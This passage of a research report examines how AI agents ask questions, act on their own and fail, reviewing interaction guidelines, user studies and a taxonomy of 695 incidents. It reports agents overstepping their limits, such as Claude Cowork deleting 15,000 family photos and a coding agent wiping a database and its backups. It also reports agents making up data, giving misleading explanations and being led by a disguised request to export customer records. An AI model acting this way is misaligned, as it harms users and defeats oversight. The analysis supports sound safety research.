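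This method works for the egg example because asking always yields 0.1 less utility than the best outcome once the answer is known. At *p* = 0.5, knowing the answer raises the expected utility from 0.75 to 0.95. That gain of 0.2 is more than the 0.1 lost by asking, so the agent should ask. At *p* = 0.95, the gain is only 0.04, so the agent should buy without asking.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed level, which designers have to tune for each task. The new method matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers chose the utilities and the penalty for asking a question. For example, they made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. Nobody supplies these values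 for a grocery order. Users could set them, as in LookOut, but most people would struggle to rate how bad an unnecessary question is on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead measures a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. This is simpler, but Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object that information about the user can be irrelevant to the task. For instance, asking Fowler what he planned to cook might reveal a lot about his goals without changing which eggs to buy. A question is useful for a decision only if some answer would change what the agent does.

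Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an agent, REVOIR, that also estimates the value of information. In one test, it cooked in a simulated household for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of what other users preferred, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these unstated preferences. A model from earlier research, trained specifically to ask questions, satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

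In another test, REVOIR answered ambiguous questions, and the simulated user could sometimes correct a wrong answer. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, counting the corrections. Free cancellation had the same effect in the egg example. The other methods did not adapt this way. Standard reasoning models asked very little when set to reason for longer, apparently because they used the extra effort to improve their answer rather than to consider whether they had understood the question.

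*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) recommends asking the user when the goal is unclear and using tools when the facts are unclear. Only Fowler knew whether he wanted to buy eggs. The delivery fee was on Instacart's website, so asking him about it would have wasted his time.

### Whether agents ask the right questions

*AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which language models asked too few questions, especially late in a conversation. Agents that lacked a detail for a tool call tended to make one up.

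More recent models still have trouble. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four of them 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. The agent received a request and incomplete records, and a person or a simulated user knew the missing facts. In one task, the records allowed the first of two vehicles to return at 11:40, but that day it had to be back by 10:00. The second vehicle had to be back by 10:40, but this didn't affect the best plan, even though it sounds just as important. The researchers used optimisation software to calculate which facts mattered.

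The first plans were unworkable on 5% to 28% of tasks when the models had all the facts from the start, and on 58% to 98% when they had to ask. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked about eight questions per task, while the worst, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked fewer than one.

Asking more questions did not solve the problem. The three models that regularly asked questions discovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts, but also 32% to 41% of similar-sounding irrelevant ones. On most of the larger tasks, they no longer discovered relevant facts at a higher rate than irrelevant ones. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11 questions on those tasks but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

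The test was harder than many real conversations because users answered only questions about a specific thing. An agent that asked "any other constraints?" learned nothing, though a real dispatcher would probably have mentioned the 10:00 deadline. The failure rates may therefore be too high for agents whose users answer open-ended questions.

When the agent proposed a wrong plan, however, people were less helpful than simulated users. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the user. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would fix it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. REVOIR's results with corrections also came from simulated users, so they warrant caution. If people often say only that something is wrong, acting first and waiting for a correction will work less well than it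 did in the simulation.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also provides some evidence from everyday use, based on millions of interactions, including many with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But the counts do not show whether it asked about the things that mattered, which is where the models in the planning tests did badly.

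### Offering help to programmers

An agent can also offer help that nobody requested. Most recent experiments on this involve programming, where software can easily detect what the user is working on.

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked 65 students to write Python programs. Each student spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, which also made suggestions unprompted. The proactive versions increased the code's pass rate on test cases by 12% to 18%.

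The students' preferences varied much more. Two versions waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and 80% and 90% of their users preferred them to the ordinary chat. A third waited only five seconds and showed five suggestions at a time instead of three. 47% of its users preferred it, and some called it distracting or annoying, although it improved their test scores about as much as one of the popular versions did.

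The proactive assistants' initiative may not explain the whole gain in test scores, because they could also read the student's code. The ordinary assistant had only what the student typed or pasted into the chat, and one student called it "pretty useless" for this reason. A fairer comparison would have given all the assistants access to the code.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared three coding assistants, each used by all 18 participants. The first responded only to requests. The second also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative. The third did the same, but showed what it was doing with a visible cursor and status messages, and sorted its conversations by the part of the code they concerned.

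| | Responds only | Proactive | Proactive and visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to interpret a response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Average rating for disruption (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |

People needed less time to understand the two proactive assistants' responses, but found both assistants more disruptive. The difference in disruption between the two was not statistically significant. People finished the tasks no faster with one assistant than with another.

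Of the assistant's 398 unprompted interventions, people used 53%, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Timing mattered a lot. People responded well when the assistant stepped in after they had run the program or changed several lines at once. Stepping in when they stopped typing worked badly, because they were often thinking hard about a problem.

Chen and colleagues had treated the same kind of pause as a good moment for a suggestion, and most of their students liked the result. The two findings may be compatible, because a badly timed suggestion does less harm if it is easy to ignore, as Horvitz's seventh principle implies. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a suggestion appeared in the chat as a single sentence that the student could expand or ignore, whereas the assistants that Pu and colleagues tested could change the code while the user was thinking about it.

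Professional developers showed a similar pattern in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study with 229 interventions. They opened the assistant's suggestions 52% of the time when it offered to review code they had just committed (saved as a finished change). When it offered more help after they had turned down one of its edits, they dismissed the offer 62% of the time. A developer who rejects an edit presumably still has the problem it was supposed to solve, so the likelihood that someone has a goal is a poor guide to whether they want help with it at that moment.

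These results are encouraging for well-timed offers, but the evidence is limited. Developers may open a suggestion without finding it useful, and only 27% of those in the field study rated the suggestions as reliable. The number of active users also fell from 18 to 8 over the five days.

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a wider body of research, advises that agents respond by default and keep non-urgent interruptions to a minimum. This may be too cautious for a programming assistant whose suggestions are easy to ignore, since many students preferred the proactive versions. The advice makes more sense for an agent that might place an order.

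### Twenty decisions in a row

LookOut made one decision for each email, but an agent that plans a family holiday has to interpret what its user wants many times, for example on the budget, the dates, the hotel and how early a flight can leave. If it makes 20 independent judgements, each 95% likely to be right, the probability that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

With the utilities from the egg example, the agent should act without asking whenever *p* is above 0.875. If *p* were 0.95 for every judgement, the agent would never ask, and nearly two thirds of holidays would contain at least one misunderstanding. To get the whole holiday right 95% of the time, it would need to be about 99.7% reliable on each judgement.

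Asking every time doesn't solve the problem either. If each question lowers utility by 0.1 and the losses add up, 20 questions lower it by 2, which is twice the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes.

In practice, the judgements are not independent. An agent that wrongly assumes the family wants to save money may choose the wrong flight, hotel and restaurants. Because mistakes cluster, more holidays turn out entirely right than the calculation predicts, but those that go wrong contain more mistakes. Asking about the budget early could prevent several mistakes, which would make the question worth much more than its effect on the next step.

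An agent on a longer job often discovers what it needs to ask only partway through, such as when a hotel turns out to be full. A rule that considers one step at a time does not account for this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one step ahead and cannot yet mix questions freely with actions. In the cooking test, it had to ask all its questions before it started.

The value of a question can also change as the agent learns more. In the task with the two vehicles, a 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride did not by itself change the best plan, but it did once the agent knew the other missing facts. The agent therefore can't rank its questions once at the start and work down the list.

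Horvitz's rule also depends on someone being there to answer. LookOut's user had just opened an email and could reply within seconds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes mixed initiative among the approaches that assume the user is involved at particular points. Fowler had left his computer by the time Operator reached the checkout. Asking him would still have saved him $31, because the eggs could wait. But if an agent is booking the last seats on a flight, an unanswered question may be as bad for the user as a wrong guess.

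## The assumption that a person judges every output

The 18 guidelines of 2019 also assume that a person judges every output. When a shop recommended a pair of shoes, the customer decided whether to buy them, so designers didn't need a rule that customers must look at the shoes before the shop charges their card. Wang and colleagues think this is why the assumption went unstated.

The main argument that the guidelines fall short for agents has four steps:

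1. The guidelines came from features whose output a person judges before anything happens.
2. Their protections, such as dismissing a suggestion, correcting it or asking for the reason, work when that person is present.
3. Agents act between points of involvement.
4. An interface can therefore follow all 18 guidelines and still leave those actions unprotected.

The conclusion is mostly right, but some of the steps need qualifying, and more of the guidelines survive than the argument suggests.

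### Features that wait for a person

Most of the features in the 2019 study waited for a person's judgment, except for filters in two of the ten product categories, email and social networks. There, AI decided what people would see before they saw it, and people can't correct a mistake about a message they don't know exists. Amershi and colleagues warned that automatic filtering can do real harm by hiding information and can act against the user's goals. They also suggested that a product might show several options until its model was good enough to act on the user's behalf, so they foresaw systems that act first.

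"Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction" cites Donald Norman (1994) and Kristina Höök (2000), who had both already recommended safeguards such as verification steps or control over how much an intelligent system does alone. Neither measure became one of the paper's 18 guidelines.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar history of human oversight. People overseeing older AI systems checked a single output, such as a risk score, mainly for correctness. Generative AI gave them long, open-ended outputs, often with no single right answer. Agents add a stream of intermediate actions that arrive faster than anyone can review them. The position paper draws on other people's studies, rather than a new experiment, to conclude that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone.

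### Being present is not enough

The second step makes the older features sound safer than they were. Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department that contained academic references and a quotation from a court judgment that a language model had invented. The errors were visible in the text, and anyone at the firm could have corrected them before delivery, but an outside academic found them after publication. Wang and colleagues class this as a low-autonomy case.

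A person must therefore be present for dismissal and correction to work, but their presence is not enough. Going back to showing a person every output would not make an agent safe, even if that person had time to review them all.

### How long agents work alone

Agents act between the points where a person is involved, and some users want them to. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises Anthropic's study of everyday use, in which top users let the programming agent work for more than forty minutes at a time. Experienced users still supervised the agent but no longer judged each output. They approved fewer individual steps and interrupted more often when something looked unusual.

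Agents' longest stretches of work alone became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work. How long an agent runs alone thus seems to depend on its users and their tasks as well as its capabilities.

The instructions for some products now tell users not to expect to check everything. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, which covers an agent that edits files and operates programs on the user's computer, says users "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should instead watch for unexpected patterns, such as the agent opening files they never mentioned. Users can also schedule tasks to run while their computer is off, and nobody can monitor these tasks in real time.

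### Fifteen years of photographs

In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. He had given it permission to delete temporary Office files, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. Cowork deleted a folder with more than 15,000 family photographs from the past 15 years. It used a typed command that bypasses the Trash, and neither the usual recovery tools nor Apple's backup program, Time Machine, could recover the photographs. Davidov restored them after Apple's support staff told him about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

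Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which Claude admits the mistake and explains that its script deleted "what it thought was a separate empty folder". This is a good explanation, and an evaluator would have to record that Cowork followed guideline 11, "Make clear why the system did what it did", even though the explanation came after the photographs were gone.

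Guideline 8, on dismissal, would not have helped either, because there was no suggestion to dismiss. Under Guideline 10, a system should ask or do less when it is uncertain about the user's goals. If the agent's account is right, it understood the goal but was wrong about whether a folder was empty. It apparently had no doubt about this, so it had no reason to ask.

Guideline 9, "Support efficient correction", is harder to set aside because its explanation is that designers should make it easy to "edit, refine, or recover when the AI system is wrong". A strict evaluator could report a violation, since Davidov needed Apple's help to recover his files. The argument's conclusion therefore holds only if guideline 9 is read narrowly, so that correcting means editing an output, such as the text of a reminder. On a broad reading, an agent has to make its actions recoverable. Even then, the guideline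 doesn't cover what designers should do about irreversible actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

The AI Incident Database lists this incident as an allegation (*Incident 1441*) and links to a single news report, which relies on Davidov's own posts. Wang and colleagues cite it as a case where an agent misread an ordinary request, an error the user could have caught if given the chance. The screenshot suggests a different cause. If Cowork had asked Davidov whether it could delete an empty folder, he would probably have agreed. The agent's account could also be wrong, since Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes give misleading explanations of their own behaviour.

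The current version of Cowork asks for explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file, although Anthropic warns that this protection doesn't apply when the agent operates other programs through the screen. None of the 18 guidelines calls for this sensible safeguard.

### The guidelines one by one

The table below shows what each guideline would require of an agent that acts while its user is busy with something else. The sorting is this report's own analysis of the guidelines' wording and does not come from a published study.

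| Result | Guideline | When the system acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over | 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Users still need to know how often it fails |
| | 5. Match relevant social norms | Applies to the agent's emails as well as its replies to the user |
| | 6. Mitigate social biases | An agent that shortlists job applicants can be unfair too |
| | 7. Support efficient invocation | Starting a task should still be easy |
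| | 12. Remember recent interactions | "Change that booking" should work |
| | 13. Learn from user behavior | The agent can learn that the user never takes night flights |
| | 14. Update and adapt cautiously | An agent should not suddenly start doing much more unasked |
| | 15. Encourage granular feedback | The user can comment on a single choice |
| | 18. Notify users about changes | Users need to know when the agent becomes able to make payments |
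| Object changes | 1. Make clear what the system can do | From a list of features to the files, accounts and money it can reach |
| | 3. Time services based on context | From when to show a suggestion to when to act, or to call back a user who has left |
| | 4. Show contextually relevant information | From facts that help with the user's task to progress on the agent's |
| | 9. Support efficient correction | From correcting an answer to reversing an action |
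| | 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | From one output to a long chain of steps |
| | 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | From what a "dislike" changes to what an approval allows |
| | 17. Provide global controls | From what the system monitors to what it may do without asking |
| Gives no answer | 8. Support efficient dismissal | Ignoring a completed action leaves it in place |
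| | 10. Scope services when in doubt | An agent that is sure but wrong does not ask |

Nine guidelines still apply, seven apply to a different object, and only two offer no guidance. Other readers might sort a few of them differently. Guideline 10 is useful whenever an agent is unsure what its user wants, as Operator should have been before it bought the eggs. Guideline 8 would belong with the seven if "dismiss" included stopping a task under way. Horvitz came closer to this in his original 1999 principle, which called for letting users terminate a service directly.

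The bigger problem is that none of the 18 guidelines requires an agent to get consent for a specific action, to stop safely halfway through a task, or to give up its access when the task is done. Working through the full list would not prompt an evaluator to check for any of these.

The guidelines whose object changes may also be harder to check. An evaluator can see whether a user can edit a reminder, but an "undo" button doesn't prove that an agent can restore a deleted folder, because that requires a copy. Wang and colleagues make the related point that people can undo an action only if it left intact whatever they need to reverse it, so reversibility depends on what the agent has permission to do, and designers can't add it to the interface afterwards.

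All 18 guidelines concern the system's behaviour towards its user. In one collected case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. That person had never used the agent, so no explanation, setting or feedback button in its interface could have helped them.

### What went wrong in 695 incidents

The gym incident comes from the largest study so far of how interactions between people and agents fail. In 2026, Wang and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a taxonomy based on 695 incidents. They took these from the 3,754 records in two public collections, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository and the AI Incident Database.

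They first looked for records that involved any of 98 known agent products, carried an "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 of these because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

The team defined agents broadly, including chatbots and voice assistants that do little on their own, to provide a baseline for comparison. They classed an incident as low autonomy if the user was involved each time the system contributed, and as high autonomy if the system took the lead while the user only delegated, approved or observed. This gave 453 low-autonomy incidents (65%) and 242 high-autonomy ones (35%).

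To find the types of failure, two of the researchers described what had broken down in a random sample of 200 incidents and grouped similar descriptions. The team then revised the groups more than sixteen times and ended up with 12 "failure modes". An incident can belong to several.

| Stage | Failure mode | What happens | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
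| | Unclear provenance | They can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | They can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | It does more than they understood they had asked for | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
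| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop it or take over, and fails | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | Nobody can undo or put right the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioral drift | Its behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
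| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | People come to rely on it for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 49 | 5 |

Two researchers independently classified 139 of the incidents to test whether the categories were clear. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear role, and was 0.95 for the autonomy level. These values are high, so the categories are clear at least to the people who devised them, but the team did not test them on outsiders.

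The same failure mode often looks different at low and high autonomy. At low autonomy, an undetected failure is typically a finished document that looks correct, like the Deloitte report. In a high-autonomy example, Lovable, an agent that builds websites, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. The flaw spread to more than 170 published apps before anyone noticed, and one of those apps exposed the records of 18,697 users.

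Repair changes in a similar way. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the claim, but it came back after three days. The system was still producing the claim, so Microsoft could in principle make it stop. In the gym case, the agent had stopped, but the damage remained.

High- and low-autonomy incidents differ most in "no timely intervention", where 54 of the 60 cases are at high autonomy. This category accounts for 22% of high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of low-autonomy ones. In one case, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request disguised as routine administration. The agent had no approval step, and the firm's log recorded the export only after the data had left.

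Dependency shows the opposite pattern, with only 5 of 54 cases at high autonomy. Most of the others concern people who became attached to chatbots or confided in them, which takes only repeated conversation. The exceptions include a driver who had used Tesla's Autopilot for months without trouble. On his last trip, he used it for 37 minutes and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

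These two contrasts support the third step of the argument, but they follow partly from the definitions. An incident counts as high autonomy when the agent proceeds without involving its user at each contribution, so it is unsurprising that people had no chance to intervene in many of these cases. A conversation with a companion chatbot is low autonomy almost by definition, since the user takes part in every exchange.

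### Why the counts do not measure prevalence

The table does not show how often each failure happens. A failure enters either collection only after someone notices it and, usually, a journalist writes about it. Wang and colleagues expect the record to overrepresent severe cases, consumer products and stories from the English-language press. Failures that a company catches internally rarely appear. The count for "failure goes undetected" must be especially incomplete, because it includes only failures that somebody eventually detected.

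Low-autonomy incidents outnumber high-autonomy ones by almost two to one, but this does not show that chatbots are riskier than agents. Comparing their risks would require knowing how many times people used each kind of system, and neither collection records that.

The team checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that rate holds for the rest, the search also missed about 230 relevant incidents, roughly a quarter of the total. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes, which supports the categories, but the counts may be too low.

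The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones come from the later years. A difference between the two levels could therefore reflect better models, different products or changes in what journalists found interesting, rather than autonomy.

This matters for the study's main conclusion, that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how a company has set up an agent and not just on the underlying model. The conclusion is plausible, since Operator could not have bought the eggs if OpenAI had allowed it only to report prices. But the incidents involve different models doing different jobs, so they can't isolate the effect of the setup. Wang and colleagues propose the right test, which is to keep the model and task the same and vary only how the user is involved.

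### Are the guidelines durable?

Defenders of the older guidelines can point out that all 12 failure modes occur at both levels of autonomy. Well before agents arrived, people had trouble seeing, stopping and undoing what a system did, so advice about these problems should remain useful. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that interaction guidelines outlast the technology they came from, because they depend on how people and agents relate rather than on how the agent works internally. They also argue that more capable agents make such guidance more urgent.

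The sorting above partly supports Zhu and colleagues, since half of the 2019 guidelines carry over unchanged. But they were answering a different objection, that much of the research behind their own 14 principles predates agents built on language models. They were not defending the 2019 list, which they describe as made mainly for bounded tasks such as search and recommendations. They think it does not fully cover long-running shared control, memory between sessions or recovery from complex failures. They also argue for their claim about durability but do not test it. The same four people wrote both papers, so the taxonomy is not independent support.

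The taxonomy is weaker evidence for durability than it first appears, because Wang and colleagues built the categories from a collection in which about two thirds of the incidents were low autonomy. The first categories came from a random sample of 200 incidents. If that sample had the same mix, around 130 of them involved a system that did little on its own. Categories drawn from such cases will tend to suit them. The researchers acknowledge that a collection with more autonomous agents might have led them to divide the failures differently. They describe the presence of all 12 failure modes at both levels of autonomy as a property of the taxonomy, not a claim about agents.

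Some of the categories are also so broad that they group together failures that may need different safeguards. "No timely intervention" includes both a false news alert from Apple about the winner of a darts championship and the PocketOS case, in which a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody could step in in either case, but Apple could publish a correction, whereas the company needed a backup that the agent could not reach.

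The high-autonomy group is also coarse. It includes both users who approve a plan before work begins and users who see only a summary at the end, although those who approve a plan have a chance to prevent the failure. The researchers used only two levels because incident reports rarely contain enough detail for more.

They also had to change the structure they took from the 2019 guidelines, which have a separate stage for what a user should learn at the start. With agents, questions about what the system is and can do stayed open throughout the task, so the team merged this stage into "during interaction". This small change suggests that an introduction on the first screen is not enough for a system that may do something new an hour later.

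### Twelve problems of communication

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve problems that designers of agents need to solve. Four of its eight authors, Saleema Amershi, Daniel Weld, Adam Fourney and Eric Horvitz, also worked on the 2019 guidelines, with Amershi as lead author. Bansal and colleagues think it appropriate to revisit the existing guidelines, which in their view cover the need to clarify what a system is doing, but not how to do so for something as complex as a modern agent.

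They start from the idea of common ground, which comes from research on conversation. Two people who work together need to share certain knowledge and assumptions, and to check now and then that they do. For a person and an agent, this means agreeing on what the person wants and how the agent will try to achieve it. The last column of the table is an original comparison with the 2019 list.

| Problem | Example | Nearest 2019 guideline |
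|---|---|---|
| **From user to agent** | | |
| What should the agent achieve? | It plans a business trip as a holiday | 10 |
| What preferences should it respect? | It puts private data in a shared document | 13 and 17 |
| What should it do differently next time? | It fixes one bug and introduces another | 15 |
| **From agent to user** | | |
| What can it do? | It can browse the web, but its programming tool cannot | 1 |
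| What is it about to do? | It deletes old files that the user meant to review | None |
| What is it doing now? | It can't find some data, so it starts filing a freedom of information request | 4, in part |
| Were there side effects? | It books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card | None |
| Was the goal achieved? | It delivers a 100-page literature review that takes great effort to check | 11, in part |
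| **In both directions** | | |
| How can the user verify its behaviour? | Its repair to a program removes an unrelated function | None |
| How can it behave consistently? | It draws the same chart in a different style each time | 14, in part |
| How much detail should it give? | It asks about the tone of every routine email | None |
| Which past interactions should it consider? | It has years of conversations with a researcher to draw on | 12 and 13 |

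The problems with a close counterpart mostly concern what the user wants and what the system can do. Those with little or none concern the work itself: what the agent is about to do, what else it changed, and how anyone can check. Sorting the 18 guidelines revealed gaps in roughly the same areas. This agreement carries some weight because Bansal and colleagues compiled their list differently, from the literature and their own experience of building agents. It doesn't show how common or serious the problems are, because the researchers ran no user study and most of their examples are imagined.

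In one of their tests, the researchers asked ChatGPT to plot a well-known dataset about leaves. ChatGPT could browse the web, but the tool it used to write and run the program had no internet access, so it made up data and plotted that instead. Telling the user that ChatGPT could browse the web would have satisfied guideline 1 but misled them. Bansal and colleagues list other things people need to know about an agent, including what information it can access, whether it can make permanent changes, and whether they can interrupt it without side effects.

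They propose tentative solutions for most of the problems, but some conflict. They suggest that an agent should ask permission before actions that are costly, irreversible or likely to go against the user's preferences, and perhaps proceed with the rest without asking, to avoid overloading the user. In one of their examples, an agent that manages social media accounts reports every draft and schedule change. The user gets dozens of messages and overlooks one saying that the agent has moved a post to the day of a sensitive industry event, and the post causes a backlash. The agent had treated the change as minor. To flag it, the agent would have needed to know which changes the user wanted to decide on personally.

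## How much authority an agent is given and how long it lasts

The user in the social media example could have avoided the backlash by deciding beforehand which posts the agent might move without asking. That is a decision about delegated authority, which covers what an agent may act on and decide, and for how long. People often confuse it with capability, which is what the agent is able to do, and with autonomy, which is how much the agent does before involving the user again.

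An agent's authority is different from its capability and its autonomy. An agent that can find the right website and get through the checkout has the capability to buy museum tickets. If it goes from the first search to a full basket without stopping to ask the user, it has a good deal of autonomy. Its authority depends on what it can pay with, which might be nothing, a card with a $100 limit, or an account that holds every card the family owns.

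What an agent can do or is permitted to do can vary separately from how independently it acts. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine one agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy, although it can do far less. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also separates permission to take part in an action from how independently an agent may carry it out. Under its scheme, one agent may only propose a payment, another may make it once a person approves, and a third may make it alone within fixed limits.

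Wang and colleagues report that the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups was doing routine work on a test system. It used an access token, a sort of password for software, that someone had issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed the agent to delete live data, though nothing made that obvious. The agent might have stopped to ask if it had been given less autonomy, and a narrower token would have prevented the deletion.

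### Older scales of automation

Engineers graded automation long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest, the computer decides and acts by itself. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

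A single number hides which part of a job the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the work into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree:

- acquiring information, such as reading the museum's opening hours
- analysing it, such as comparing the price of a family ticket with four single ones
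- choosing what to do
- doing it

A ticket agent might handle the first two functions on its own, leave the choice to the user, and fill in the payment form only when told to. Parasuraman and colleagues recommended judging such a design mainly by its effects on human performance, then by factors such as reliability and the consequences of mistakes. They argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so a designer who automates one function should check how the person's remaining work has changed.

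### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the work that automation leaves to human operators in factory processes and, to a lesser extent, aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

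Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After months of only watching the controls, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

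Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

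Some of this applies less to agents. Bainbridge considered take-over hardest where a process cannot stop, as with an aircraft in flight, whereas an agent buying museum tickets can stop at the checkout and wait. But agents seem at least as hard to monitor. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and an agent that finds a broken page on the museum's website may switch to a reseller's without telling the user. Bainbridge's operators had at least learned to run the plant, while most people who use an agent have had no training in supervising one.

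A design rule from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that users have an active role with meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because people who only watch lose track of what the system is doing and may eventually lose their skills. Some newer scales for agents are based on the same concern and describe the user's role.

### From operator to observer

Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role, and illustrate them with one agent that researches the economic effects of AI. They keep the model, its tools and the request the same at every level to show that designers choose an agent's autonomy and that it does not simply follow from capability. The table applies their levels to the museum tickets.

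| User's role | How the agent works | Buying the tickets | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | It helps on request or makes suggestions | The user fills the basket, and the agent explains the ticket types | Plan and decide everything |
| 2. Collaborator | It shares the planning and the work | The agent checks opening hours while the user chooses tickets | Edit the plan directly and take over at any time |
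| 3. Consultant | It leads, and asks for preferences and advice | It asks whether the family would rather go early or pay less | Send it messages, pause it and request changes |
| 4. Approver | It works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | It picks four tickets for 11:00 and asks for a yes or no | Approve, refuse or supply a password |
| 5. Observer | It makes every decision and works around obstacles | It buys the tickets and records the purchase | Read the log or use an emergency off-switch |

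Consultants and approvers are easy to confuse because the agent asks both of them questions. A consultant helps shape the choice, while an approver sees one the agent has already made. The approver's role suits tasks with many small decisions, where asking about each would tire the user and a bad one would do little harm. The researchers recommend the operator's role for high-stakes work that takes expertise. Museum tickets could fit either of the middle roles, depending largely on whether the museum gives refunds.

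An agent's autonomy level describes its design, which may differ from what happens in use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang class OpenAI's Operator as a level 2 agent, so its user should be a collaborator. But when Operator skipped one confirmation, Geoffrey Fowler learned only afterward that it had bought his eggs, which put him roughly in an observer's position.

The same label can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one in which the AI is the consultant and does nothing until a person calls on it. In the five-level scale above, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. A company that advertises a "level 3" agent or a "consultant" therefore tells its customers very little unless it names the scale.

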